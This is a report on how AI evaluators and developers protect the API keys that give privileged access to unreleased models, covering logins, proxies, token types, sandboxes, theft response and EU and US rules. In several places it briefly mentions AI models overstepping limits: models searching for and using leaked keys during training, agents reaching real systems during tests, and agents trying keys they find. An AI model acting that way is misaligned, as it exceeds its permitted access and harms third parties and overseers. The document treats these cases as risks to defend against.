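The researcher first logs in through METR's central login service, which accepts only FIDO2. In this standard, a security key or the laptop itself holds a private key and uses it to sign a challenge from the website. The signature covers the site's address, so one collected by a fake login page doesn't work on the real site. There is also no password to guess. The hackers who targeted METR in May tried phishing and passwords leaked from other services, and FIDO2 is designed to defeat both. It also makes a login harder to lend, because the owner would have to hand over the security key or laptop.

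FIDO2 protects only the moment of login. Malware on a user's laptop could still copy the session cookie, the small file that keeps them logged in. METR therefore also controls which programs and browser extensions can run on approved devices, and most services accept logins only from those devices.

Next, the laptop joins METR's virtual private network, which requires the same login. The servers that provide model access have private addresses, so no one can reach them from the open internet. Requests to the models then go through a proxy, a program that forwards only permitted requests. METR's proxy checks a token with every request, so being on the network is not enough to use the models.

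In a common version of this design, the proxy also holds the developer's API key and adds it to each outgoing request. METR doesn't state whether its proxy does this. In this setup, researchers never have the key, so they can't leak it. When someone leaves a project, the evaluator changes one entry in the proxy instead of issuing everyone a new key. The proxy can also record who made each request.

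The design works only if every request has to go through the proxy. The agents on the METR researcher's personal server had the developer's key, which worked even though the server was outside METR's network. Developers can prevent this by accepting a key only from listed network addresses, a feature that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer. If the key had worked only from METR's network, the researcher's agents could not have used it on the personal server, and a copy would have been useless to the thief. Adding the server to the list would have given much weaker protection, because the attacker had set up a permanent login to it and could have sent requests through it.

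IP allowlists are easy to get wrong. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, a project's list replaces the organisation's list, so a loose project list overrides a strict organisation list.

A proxy that holds many keys is also a valuable target, as LiteLLM was in October. Commercial platforms for testing AI applications have the same weakness. Secure Blink's *Braintrust confirms AWS cloud breach* (2026) reports that one of them, Braintrust, told every customer in May 2026 to replace the keys stored with it after someone broke into one of its cloud accounts. Braintrust had confirmed only one affected customer at that point.

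In October, an intruder used a key from an inactive account to enter a few internal test workspaces at Comet, the company behind the evaluation platform Opik. The account had no administrator rights, but the intruder still obtained 29 keys to AI providers (Brinsa, 2026, *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*). An evaluator can limit this kind of loss by storing each developer's key separately, so that one break-in doesn't give access to every model.

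### What the developer's server checks

When the request reaches the developer, the server looks up who owns the key. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes three types of key. A personal key acts as one user and stops working when that user leaves the organisation. A service account key acts as a non-human identity, which suits automated tests. The older workspace key has no individual owner, so it keeps working after its creator leaves. Using personal keys for individual work and a service account for each automated project would avoid most of the forgotten copies that build up when a team shares one key.

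Google has been making a similar change, and announced that its Gemini models would reject standard API keys from September 2026. Google's permission system can't check the caller behind a standard key, according to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*. The newer authorisation keys act as a service account. A thief can still copy an authorisation key, because it ties a request to an identity but not to a device.

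The server then checks whether that identity may use the requested model. According to OpenAI's *Admin APIs*, an organisation can give each project an allowlist of models it may use or a denylist of models it may not. An allowlist is safer for unreleased models because a project can't use a new checkpoint in the organisation's account until someone adds it to the list, whereas a project with a denylist can use it until someone blocks it. A thief with an ordinary key can't edit either list, because that takes a separate administrator key.

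Permissions can also widen without anyone deciding to widen them. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* describes keys for services such as Google Maps that later gained access to Gemini. Companies had published these keys on purpose and had no reason to hide them at the time.

An unpublished model name or address can't replace the entitlement check. An API key is also a secret string, but it is random and belongs to one account, and its owner can replace it without disturbing anyone else. A model's name is usually a readable word that follows a pattern, and every tester uses the same one. It appears in configuration files, logs and error messages, and changing it interrupts everyone's work. Names also leak. The public first learned that Mythos existed because Anthropic had left details in a publicly accessible database, according to Value The Markets'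 *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, which draws on reporting by Fortune.

Hiding workspace names is a useful addition to other controls. Anthropic's API gives the same "not found" reply for a workspace that doesn't exist and for one that the key can't access, so someone guessing names can't tell when a guess is right. This works only because the server checks permission before it answers.

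Once the server has accepted the key and the requested model, it applies the account's safety settings. An evaluator can ask the developer to limit a classifier exemption to one project with its own credentials, so that a key for routine work gives access only to the ordinary configuration. OpenAI also lets customers set data retention by project. An evaluator could keep zero data retention for confidential tests and allow prompts to be stored for the rest, which would leave a record to examine if a key were stolen.

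The last step is logging. The proxy's log records which person made a request, and the developer's log records the key, the model and the number of tokens. METR sends the logs from most of its systems to a single monitoring program. OpenAI's audit logs record user actions and changes to settings, so they can show that someone edited a project's permissions. Requests made with Google's authorisation keys don't appear in the usage figures for the service account the keys act as, so an administrator who watches only those figures would miss them.

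### Short-lived tokens

A long-lived key works until someone revokes it, and some owners take months to do so. A short-lived token limits the damage even if nobody notices the theft. OpenAI and Anthropic both issue such tokens through workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity with credentials it already has:

1. The cloud platform where the program runs gives it a signed statement of its identity, which expires soon.
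2. The program sends the statement to the developer.
3. The developer checks the signature and compares the statement with rules the customer has set, for example that only one named project may connect.
4. The developer returns a token that the program sends with its requests.

The program never stores an API key. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, OpenAI's tokens last at most an hour, and the program has to prove its identity again to get another. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* lets customers choose a lifetime *L* between one minute and 24 hours, with one hour as the default. If the signed statement has *R* left before it expires, then:

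token lifetime = the smaller of *L* and 2*R*, but at least 60 seconds

With the default setting, the token lasts 20 minutes if the statement has 10 minutes left. The rule keeps a token from remaining valid long after the identity behind it expires.

The earlier invented example had a rate limit of 200,000 tokens a minute. At that rate, a thief could use at most 12 million tokens before a one-hour credential expired, compared with 864 million in three days with an uncapped key. Thieves will usually get less than the full hour because they are unlikely to copy the credential the moment it is issued.

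Short lifetimes help less against an attacker who controls the machine, because the attacker can use it to keep requesting new tokens. Anthropic also warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier, such as a cloud password that can produce the signed statements, undermines federation. If Anthropic's software finds an API key on the machine, it uses the key and ignores federation, so a team could believe it had moved to short-lived tokens while its programs still ran on an old key.

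### Tokens tied to a device or certificate

Even a short-lived token works for anyone who copies it before it expires. Two internet standards prevent this by tying the token to a private key that stays on the owner's machine.

RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS, in which the client presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, as only the server does in an ordinary encrypted web connection. The system that issues tokens puts a fingerprint of the client's certificate into each token, and the API rejects the token if it arrives over a connection made with a different client certificate.

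RFC 9449 describes a method called demonstrating proof of possession (DPoP), which needs no certificates. The client creates a pair of keys, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. With each request, the client signs the request's address and the time with the private key. A thief who copies the token can't produce these signatures, and a copied signature works only for one kind of request and for a short time.

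Under either standard, an attacker who controls the machine can still use the token from there. If the private key sits in a security chip that doesn't release it, the attacker loses access as soon as the owner cuts off the machine.

OpenAI's version gives most of this protection but does not bind tokens to certificates as RFC 8705 does. According to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, a customer can require a client certificate in addition to the key or token, so an outsider with only the token cannot use the API. But the server checks the two independently, so a token copied from one program would work with a certificate stolen from another program in the same project. OpenAI also doesn't check issuers' lists of revoked certificates, so an evaluator that loses a certificate has to change its settings at OpenAI, not just tell the issuer.

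| Credential | What a thief can do with a copy | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | Use it from anywhere until someone revokes it | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI |
| Key limited to listed addresses | Use it only through a machine at a listed address | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Expiring key | Use it from anywhere until it expires | Anthropic, from 3 hours; AWS, 12 hours by default for Claude |
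| Federated token | Use it from anywhere, usually for an hour or less | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Key or token plus a client certificate | Nothing without an accepted certificate and its private key | OpenAI; xAI for enterprise customers on request |
| Token tied to a private key (RFC 8705 or DPoP) | Nothing without that private key | OpenAI states that its tokens use neither; Anthropic lists neither |

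The xAI entry comes from xAI's *mTLS Authentication*. All the controls in the table are features of public APIs. Developers seldom publish the terms on which evaluators connect, so a privileged key may have more or less protection than the table suggests.

### Codenames and separated projects at METR

A thief who can't query a model may still learn about it from an evaluator's messages and files. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and begins the names of chat channels and documents with their level. For each unreleased model, it makes a secret copy of its evaluation code that only the people on that evaluation can open.

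The animal codenames protect information that these permissions can't. METR's staff use them even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean, and they refer to the developer as the codename's "lab". METR warns staff that calendar entries appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. It also warns them about saying that METR does not have access to a particular model, since a listener could work out by elimination which models it does have access to. New employees practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview.

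A codename limits what an intruder learns from a stolen chat account, which might otherwise show who has access to which model. It would not stop someone who had a working credential, and METR doesn't rely on it for that. The system's weak point is that people have to sort information correctly, as the misfiled transcripts behind METR's public site showed in May. To back up its rules, METR periodically reviews who has access and logs slips and near-misses.

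### Why keys belong outside the sandbox

Evaluators usually run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. A separate program, often called the harness, sends the model's requests to the developer and passes the resulting commands to the sandbox. If the harness also runs inside the sandbox, the model can read the API key, as it could on the METR researcher's server in March.

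The safest arrangement is to run the harness outside the sandbox, so that the sandbox needs neither a key nor a connection to the developer. Some agents are single programs that have to run entirely inside the sandbox. For these, the evaluator can allow one connection, to a proxy that adds the key after the request leaves the sandbox. In August, Anthropic asked its partners to keep keys out of the environment where they test models with reduced cyber safeguards, and to allow no outside connection except the one to the model.

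Both arrangements also protect keys from the model under test, which matters because OpenAI's models have searched for keys and used them. They keep keys out of transcripts too, since an agent can't repeat a string it has never seen. Anyone who takes over the sandbox can still send requests to the model through the proxy during the run, so the proxy should fix which model a run may use, cap its tokens and close the connection when the run ends.

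### Noticing a theft

Spending alerts are the simplest form of detection. OpenAI can notify an organisation when a project's spending passes a chosen amount. An alert doesn't stop anything by itself, and it doesn't work when usage has no price, as with METR's free credits. An alert on the number of tokens would have avoided that problem.

Alerts work well for an owner whose usage is steady, such as the small Mexican company. An evaluator may send few requests for a week and then run thousands of tests overnight, so its normal traffic looks like theft.

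False alarms quickly outnumber real ones when theft is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief is active on one day in 1,000, and that the alert goes off on 90% of those days and 5% of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days, it would produce about 0.9 true alarms and 50 false ones, so less than 2% of alarms would be genuine. Staff who had seen dozens of harmless alarms could easily dismiss the real one. After the March theft, METR worked to remove alerts that were only noise and added monitoring for unusual use of keys.

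Comparing the evaluator's token records with the developer's avoids much of this difficulty. If all of an evaluator's requests go through its proxy, the two counts for a key should match. If the proxy recorded 40 million tokens and the developer recorded 65 million, somebody used 25 million without going through the proxy, even if the total looks normal. METR's staff made a rougher comparison of this kind when they noticed the March theft. The method needs only token counts, so it also works under zero data retention.

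Decoy keys like those in Moore's experiment produce few false alarms because no legitimate program uses them. An evaluator could leave decoys where an intruder would look, such as in a configuration file on a researcher's server. A thief who takes only the real key will not trigger a decoy. If the agent under test can read a decoy, an alarm may mean that the agent tried it, which the evaluator would also want to know.

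The speed of detection depends on how quickly staff respond to alerts. In February METR's system asked staff to confirm new logins and escalated any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. At the example's rate limit, a thief could use 144 million tokens in that time, nearly twice the median for a successful attack on AISI's simulated network. A shorter deadline for privileged keys would be an easy improvement if false alarms were rare enough for staff to answer alerts at night.

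### Responding to a theft

The order of the response matters because some steps destroy information or give the thief more time. An evaluator should revoke the credential first. METR withdrew all the researcher's access, which was sensible because it didn't know what else the attacker had reached. Anthropic's console lets a customer disable a key and re-enable it later, so an evaluator can act on a suspicion and lose only a few minutes if the traffic turns out to be its own.

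In its checklist for leaked keys, Google advises customers to create a new key, update their application and only then disable the old one, to avoid downtime. That order may suit a shop whose website depends on the key. For an evaluator with access to a model without safeguards, an interrupted test does far less harm than another hour of stolen access.

Revocation may not take effect at once. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes ten trials in which Leon created and deleted Google keys, sending three to five requests a second until the servers stopped accepting them. The deleted keys worked for another 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, servers accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another. Leon works for Aikido, a company that sells security products, but he describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat it.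 Google declined to change the behaviour. Its newer Gemini keys stopped working in about a minute and its service account keys in about five seconds, so the delay depends on the type of credential.

At the example's rate limit, someone could use 4.6 million tokens in 23 minutes, enough for about 900 answers of 5,000 tokens each. Other emergency measures can be slow too. OpenAI says changes to its address lists may take up to 15 minutes.

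The next task is to preserve evidence. METR stopped the researcher's server and made an image (an exact copy) of its disk. It also imaged the laptop before wiping it. Wiping first might have destroyed evidence of how the attacker got in and of the permanent login they had added.

After a leak, the evaluator should replace, or rotate, every credential on the affected machine, because the attacker could have read all of them. Aqua and LiteLLM each missed at least one, so the evaluator should check the work afterward, for example by sending a request with each old credential and confirming that the server refuses it. Leon's results suggest repeating this test for half an hour, since one server may reject a key that another still accepts.

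The evaluator also has to tell the developer about the leak. For a privileged key, it should do so within minutes, alongside the revocation. The developer can block the account, restore the classifiers or withdraw the checkpoint, and it may hold the only record of what the thief asked. The warning can also come from the developer, as at Comet, where an AI provider noticed the unusual activity.

Reviewing the logs comes last because it takes longest. The evaluator needs to learn when the first unfamiliar request arrived, which models the thief used and whether the thief created further credentials. METR's staff searched the logs by hand and with AI agents. The records can be ambiguous. Google's usage graph, for example, groups requests made with any deleted key under one "unknown" label, so an investigator can't tell from the graph whether a request came from a thief or from a forgotten program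 that still uses an old key.

### Which controls would have helped

The table compares these controls with the known incidents. Its judgements are based on public accounts, some of them incomplete, and assume that the owner had set up each control correctly. Mythos Preview and Sora often appear in the last column because technical controls do little when someone with access wants to share it.

| Control | Would probably have stopped | Would have shortened or limited | Would have missed |
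|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO2 login on approved devices | Phishing and password attacks like those on METR in May | Mythos Preview, if friends used the contractor's login on their own computers | METR in March and the xAI keys, since a copied key needs no login |
| Key accepted only from the owner's network | Outside use of METR's key in March and of the xAI keys | Theft of keys stored with Braintrust and Comet, if the keys worked only from those platforms | Mythos Preview, if the group worked inside the vendor environment |
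| Entitlement check for each model | Mythos Preview, if changing a model name was enough to get in | METR in March, where the key opened only public models | Sora, whose testers had permission |
| Separate credentials for each person | None | Sora, by letting OpenAI cut off only the protesters | LiteLLM in October, where the attacker used engineers' own tokens |
| One-hour tokens | Use of the xAI keys weeks after publication | METR in March, once METR had cut off the server | Mythos Preview, because the contractor could log in again |
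| Tokens tied to a private key | Outside use of the xAI keys | METR in March, by confining the thief to the researcher's server | Sora, where the testers could make the requests themselves |
| Keys outside the sandbox | METR in March, if the agents had run in a sandbox | None | Braintrust and Comet, where the platform stored the keys |
| Spending and usage alerts | None | METR in March and the Mexican company | Mythos Preview, if the group's usage was small |
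| Decoy keys | None | LiteLLM in October, where the attacker tested stolen logins | Mythos Preview and Sora |
| Complete and tested revocation | LiteLLM in October | The xAI employee's key, which still worked 59 days after a warning | Mythos Preview, until somebody noticed |

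## Security requirements for developers and evaluators

Some developers and evaluators adopt the controls described above by choice, and others because a law, standard or contract requires them. Many of these requirements aim to prevent the theft of model weights. A stolen API key lets someone use a model without copying its weights, so such requirements may not cover it unless they also prohibit unauthorised access to the model.

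### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls, begin on 2 August 2026, according to the same overview. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

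The Code's commitments bind the developers that sign it. The commitments affect evaluators only through the conditions those developers attach to access.

The Code's signatories commit to protecting their models well enough that the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" are acceptable. Because the Code lists unauthorised access separately from theft, it probably includes using a model through a stolen or borrowed key. The commitment doesn't apply to a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a developer might be able to claim this exemption for an older model fairly soon.

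Each signatory must name the attackers it intends to withstand. These include "non-state external threats", which the Code defines as roughly ten experienced professionals with no prior access to the target who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Signatories must also consider insider threats, meaning hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks. A contractor who lends a login to friends out of curiosity fits this definition poorly, because the act is neither clearly hostile nor accidental.

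The general network security measures in Appendix 4 include "restrictions on device and account sharing" and multi-factor authentication, which are the measures most relevant to the Mythos Preview case. They protect the signatory's own network, and the wording leaves unclear whether a signatory must impose them on a vendor. A signatory may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI.

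Most of the remaining measures concern weights. They include a register of every stored copy, encryption, restricted entry to data centres and background checks on staff who could reach the files. A separate list covers "interface-access to unreleased model parameters", and whether it applies to an evaluator's API access depends on what counts as an interface:

- If an API counts, the signatory has to approve each person and program that uses it, enforce this with multi-factor authentication and recheck the list at least every six months.
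- If the phrase means only internal software that can read the weights, an evaluator's key falls outside the list.

The Code's glossary doesn't define the phrase. The stated aims, such as reducing the risk that someone extracts the parameters, favour the narrower reading. However, one suggested measure, limiting the rate of output, would suit an API. Even on the broader reading, a check every six months is slow compared with the known incidents. A tester who left a project just after one check could keep access for almost six months.

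### What the Code requires for external testing

Much of the need for privileged credentials comes from Appendix 3 of the Code, under which evaluation teams should receive adequate access to the model. As appropriate, this includes access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Signatories also agree to consider the risk that this access poses to the model's security and to "implement appropriate security measures for the evaluations", so the developer remains responsible for securing the access it grants.

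Signatories to the Code must normally use independent external evaluators as well as their own teams. Evaluators must have expertise, agree to protect confidential information, and have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols". The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but does not require evaluators to have a particular certificate or a minimum set of controls. An evaluator with an outside audit and one with only a written policy could both qualify if the developer accepts them.

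The AI Office can check that choice to some extent. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the Office a Model Report, which explains why the developer chose its evaluators, what access they had and which security measures protect the model. The public may see much less, because signatories publish only a summary, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluator's express permission. This keeps a developer from learning the test questions and training its model to pass. Like zero data retention, it can also leave the developer with no record of a thief's requests. To meet both needs, an evaluator could permit a third party to hold the logs under seal and open them only after a suspected theft.

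Signatories promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test models after release and follow certain rules. Among other things, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse users' data or use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public. Because the rules concern intentional conduct, an evaluator whose key is stolen doesn't lose this protection for that reason alone. None of the rules requires evaluators to keep their keys secure.

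### Standards written for weights

The Code mentions RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as guidance that signatories can use to show that their security is adequate. RAND, an American research organisation, grades security by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably withstand:

| Level | Attacker the developer could probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
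| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The ten-person team with €1 million described in the Code closely resembles RAND's description of a level 3 attacker. For privileged access, the levels are mainly useful for describing possible attackers. A developer could reach SL3 for its weights and still give an evaluator a plain bearer key that an amateur could find online and use.

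The security half of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard also focuses on theft of model weights. In May 2025 the company said that it had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included hacktivists, criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not insiders with access to the systems that process the weights, or states that specifically target the company. Anthropic reported that it had added more than 100 controls and that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, within its planned range of 5% to 10%.

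Anthropic focused on model weights because stealing them would give a thief the prolonged access that a weapons project needs. It noted that its security programme also covers cloud systems and customer data, but the standard sets no comparable test for credentials.

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. A developer could satisfy the provision on weights without mentioning evaluators' API keys.

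### ISO 27001 and SOC 2

General security standards can cover API credentials. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation decides which parts of its work to include, assesses the risks and chooses controls, and an outside body audits the result before issuing a certificate. How useful an evaluator's certificate is to a developer depends on its scope, since the evaluator could leave out the systems its researchers use for experiments.

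SOC 2 is an American reporting framework in which an independent accounting firm examines an organisation's controls against criteria in one or more of five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Anthropic said in 2025 that it held an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

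METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is an example of such an examination at an external evaluator. This Type 1 report covers the platform where METR runs its evaluations, including the proxy that connects researchers to models. The accounting firm Insight Assurance assessed the controls as of 1 August 2025 and signed its opinion on 16 December. It concluded that they were suitably designed to give reasonable assurance of security, provided that they operated effectively and that Amazon, which hosts the platform, carried out the controls expected of it. The firm didn't test either condition.

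One of METR's controls, a quarterly review of who has access to its systems, illustrates the difference between the two types. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that METR had designed this review by 1 August. For a Type 2 report covering a year, the auditor would also ask for evidence of the four reviews and could find that staff had skipped one or ignored its findings. A developer deciding whether to trust an evaluator with a key would learn considerably more from a Type 2 report.

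METR chose to have only the security category examined. Its main promise to developers is confidentiality, and it does describe its codenames, separated teams and short retention of sensitive data, but the auditor gave no opinion under the confidentiality criteria. Many of the listed controls are still relevant to a developer's secrets:

- METR checks the backgrounds of new employees, and both employees and contractors sign confidentiality agreements.
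- Staff reach production systems only through an approved encrypted connection.
- METR removes departing employees' access to the systems covered within three days.
- It installs critical security updates within three days and others within seven.
- It tests its plan for responding to incidents at least once a year.

None of the listed controls specifically mentions the API keys that developers issue to METR, although managing secrets is within scope. For example, the controls state no limit on a key's lifetime and don't require keys to be tied to METR's network. Three days is also a long time for a departing employee to keep access.

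Some of the report's controls are less strict than METR's actual practice. The report allows logins with a combination of a "unique username, password, MFA, and/or SSH keys", but by February 2026 METR's central login service accepted only FIDO2. A developer that relied on the report alone would have underestimated METR's login security.

It might have overestimated others. The examination excluded developer sandboxes and accounts that METR didn't use for production. The theft in March 2026 took place on a researcher's personal server, outside the platform the auditor had examined. METR also stated in the report, three months before the theft, that it had suffered no significant incidents since August 2025. The report was correct on both points, but a key can leave an audited system in ways the audit doesn't cover.

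### Developers' own conditions

A developer can require more of an evaluator than any general standard does, because it can refuse access. Anthropic, for example, checks organisations that want an exemption from its classifiers. The checks include "basic security measures", which the Anthropic report doesn't define. The company's policy at the time gave a fuller list of measures that could make a model with reduced safeguards acceptable for trusted users: "user vetting, secure access controls, monitoring, log retention, and incident response protocols". These cover the main stages of a credential theft, from prevention to response. The policy offered them as a possible combination and set no minimum for any of them.

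Log retention conflicts with the zero data retention that some evaluators want, and with the Code's default of not storing their test runs. Under Anthropic's policy, stronger vetting or access controls might compensate for weaker logs.

The same 2025 report requires partners that host Anthropic's models to have equivalent security, including multi-factor authentication, role-based access, protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration testing. These rules cover places where the model itself is deployed, so they suit a cloud provider better than a contractor who sends requests to Anthropic's servers. It isn't clear whether they applied to the vendor environment in the Mythos Preview case.

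In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, after its models had reached real computer systems during tests. The practices are mostly meant to keep agents inside the test environment. Anthropic had paused external cyber evaluations of these models and resumed them with the practices in place, so the practices are in effect a condition of access.

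| Practice | Effect on API keys |
|---|---|
| Run tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, with the API key outside it | Protects the key from the model and from anyone who breaks into the sandbox |
| Verify this configuration before every evaluation | Protects the key if staff check where it is stored |
| Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision | May reveal a route to a key before the real test |
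| Confirm that each challenge can be solved | Indirect, since a stuck agent is more likely to look for other routes |
| State the permitted targets and actions as instructions | Little, since a thief can ignore them |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and end runs that go out of scope | May catch a model using a key it has found, but not a person who copies one from a laptop |

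The practices don't include expiry dates, separate credentials for each person, restrictions on network addresses or a deadline for reporting a theft. An evaluator could follow every practice and still lose a key as METR did in March if a researcher copied it to a personal server for other work.

They also have a narrow scope, applying in full only to cyber evaluations that partners run with their own tools. An organisation that tests biology with the biological classifiers off and the cyber safeguards on would apparently not have to follow them, although its key could be just as dangerous. Anthropic said that it was preparing companion practices for partners who use Mythos 5, which likewise runs without cyber safeguards.

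ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) identifies Irregular, an Israeli start-up, as the testing firm involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If one firm tests for several developers, each developer depends on the firm's security measures, but the others may have negotiated different ones. A shared minimum standard would also help the firm, which could follow one set of rules for all its credentials.

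OpenAI and Google belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that has come closest to such a shared approach. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) outlines its members' practices for "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose third-party assessments", to be used where appropriate. The document describes what companies do and doesn't bind them. According to its documentation, OpenAI's public API offers customers many of the necessary controls, but as optional features rather than conditions of access.

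### Government institutes

The UK and US institutes receive access by agreement with developers. In August 2024 the US institute, now CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. Such announcements list the cooperating companies but include little detail about how the institutes store credentials, who may use them, or how quickly the institutes must report a loss.

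Incidents have made some testing terms public, such as the internet access that AISI had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5. Under the August practices, if evaluators need an internet connection, Anthropic will work with them to decide whether it can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. Anthropic addressed its request to "every organization" testing the relevant models and stated no exception for governments.

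The institutes also cooperate through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Its July 2026 best-practice document is part of an effort to build common methods for measuring what advanced AI can do. These would make results easier to compare but wouldn't determine the terms of access.

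### When a stolen key must be reported

Under the Code, signatories report a "serious incident" to the AI Office when the involvement of their model leads to one of several kinds of harm. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the time the developer learns of the model's involvement:

| Harm | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
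| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A developer must also report if it thinks it reasonably likely that its model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The duty covers a model's whole life, so an incident during testing before release can qualify.

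The theft of a key will usually not trigger the five-day deadline. The European Commission's wording requires that the model's involvement led to the breach, and a thief who copies a key from a researcher's server does so without the model's help. If the thief then used the model to break into a company, the deadline would apply once the developer knew or reasonably suspected it. As far as is publicly known, the friends who built simple websites with Mythos Preview caused none of the listed harms.

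The Code's definition of exfiltration might make the rules apply to a stolen key sooner. It includes an unauthorised person's access to "weights or associated assets of a model" in secure storage. A cautious developer could treat a privileged credential as an associated asset, but the Code gives no examples of such assets, and an evaluator's key isn't normally stored with the weights.

The Code applies more clearly when a model takes the key itself. If an agent finds another company's credential during a test and uses it to enter that company's systems, the model has caused the breach, and the developer would only have to decide whether the breach was serious. OpenAI's models have already searched for and used leaked keys during training.

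A stolen key to a helpful-only model would more easily qualify as a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories have no separate duty to report near misses. They must update a Model Report if a near miss materially undermines their reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable, and the AI Office receives the new version within five business days of its approval. This duty may not cover a key lost before the model's release, because the developer may not yet have written a Model Report to update.

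The deadlines begin when the developer becomes aware of its model's role, which may never happen if it hasn't stored the thief's requests. An evaluator that discovers the theft can tell the developer, but the Code doesn't require evaluators to report. Signatories only have to make it easier for third parties to report, for example by telling them about direct channels.

The AI Act has a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in certain medical or employment decisions. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on this duty in September. A general-purpose model under test is not usually a high-risk system, so the duty is unlikely to apply when an evaluator loses a key.

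California's definition is narrower than the Code's. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Losing an API key does not by itself fall into any of these categories, however powerful the model. Mass casualties caused by someone using the key would be reportable, but by then a report could do little to limit the misuse.

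The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 came closer to covering stolen keys. It counted "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a safety incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Use of a stolen helpful-only key might well have met that test. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, so developers can't rely on the earlier wording.

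In practice, the duty to report a stolen key probably comes from the contract between evaluator and developer. METR's audited security commitments include procedures for handling breaches and notifying those affected, and METR told the developer about the March theft. A contract can set a deadline in minutes or hours, which would be more useful for revoking a key than the Code's deadlines in days. But under a contract alone, other evaluators would not learn that someone was stealing privileged keys unless one of the parties chose to tell them.

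The table compares the main requirements. "Outside checking" means checking by someone other than the organisation that has the duty.

| Standard | Duty-holder | Binding or voluntary | Coverage of API credentials | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Voluntary, as one way to meet binding duties under the AI Act | Partial: covers unauthorised access, but most detailed measures concern weights | AI Office receives the Model Report; independent security reviews where appropriate |
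| RAND's SL1 to SL5 | Developers that adopt them | Voluntary | Indirect, since the levels concern theft of weights | None built in |
| ISO 27001 | Any certified organisation | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Depends on the chosen scope and controls | Certification body |
| SOC 2 | Any organisation examined | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Through general access controls; METR's list has none specific to developers' keys | Accounting firm, on one date (Type 1) or over a period (Type 2) |
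| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard | Anthropic | Company commitment | Mainly weights | Third-party audits |
| Anthropic's classifier exemptions | Organisations that receive them | Condition of access | Yes, through vetting and monitoring, without published minimums | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's August 2026 practices | Testers of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards | Condition of access | Only where the key is kept during a test | None described |
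| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Binding | No, unless misuse of a key leads to a reportable harm | No mandatory audit |

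## How security limits affect the quality of outside testing

Meeting security conditions takes evaluators time and money, and the conditions can limit what evaluators learn about a model. How strict the conditions should be depends on whether it is worse to miss a dangerous capability or lose an API key, and developers and evaluators often weigh these risks differently.

### The case for wider access

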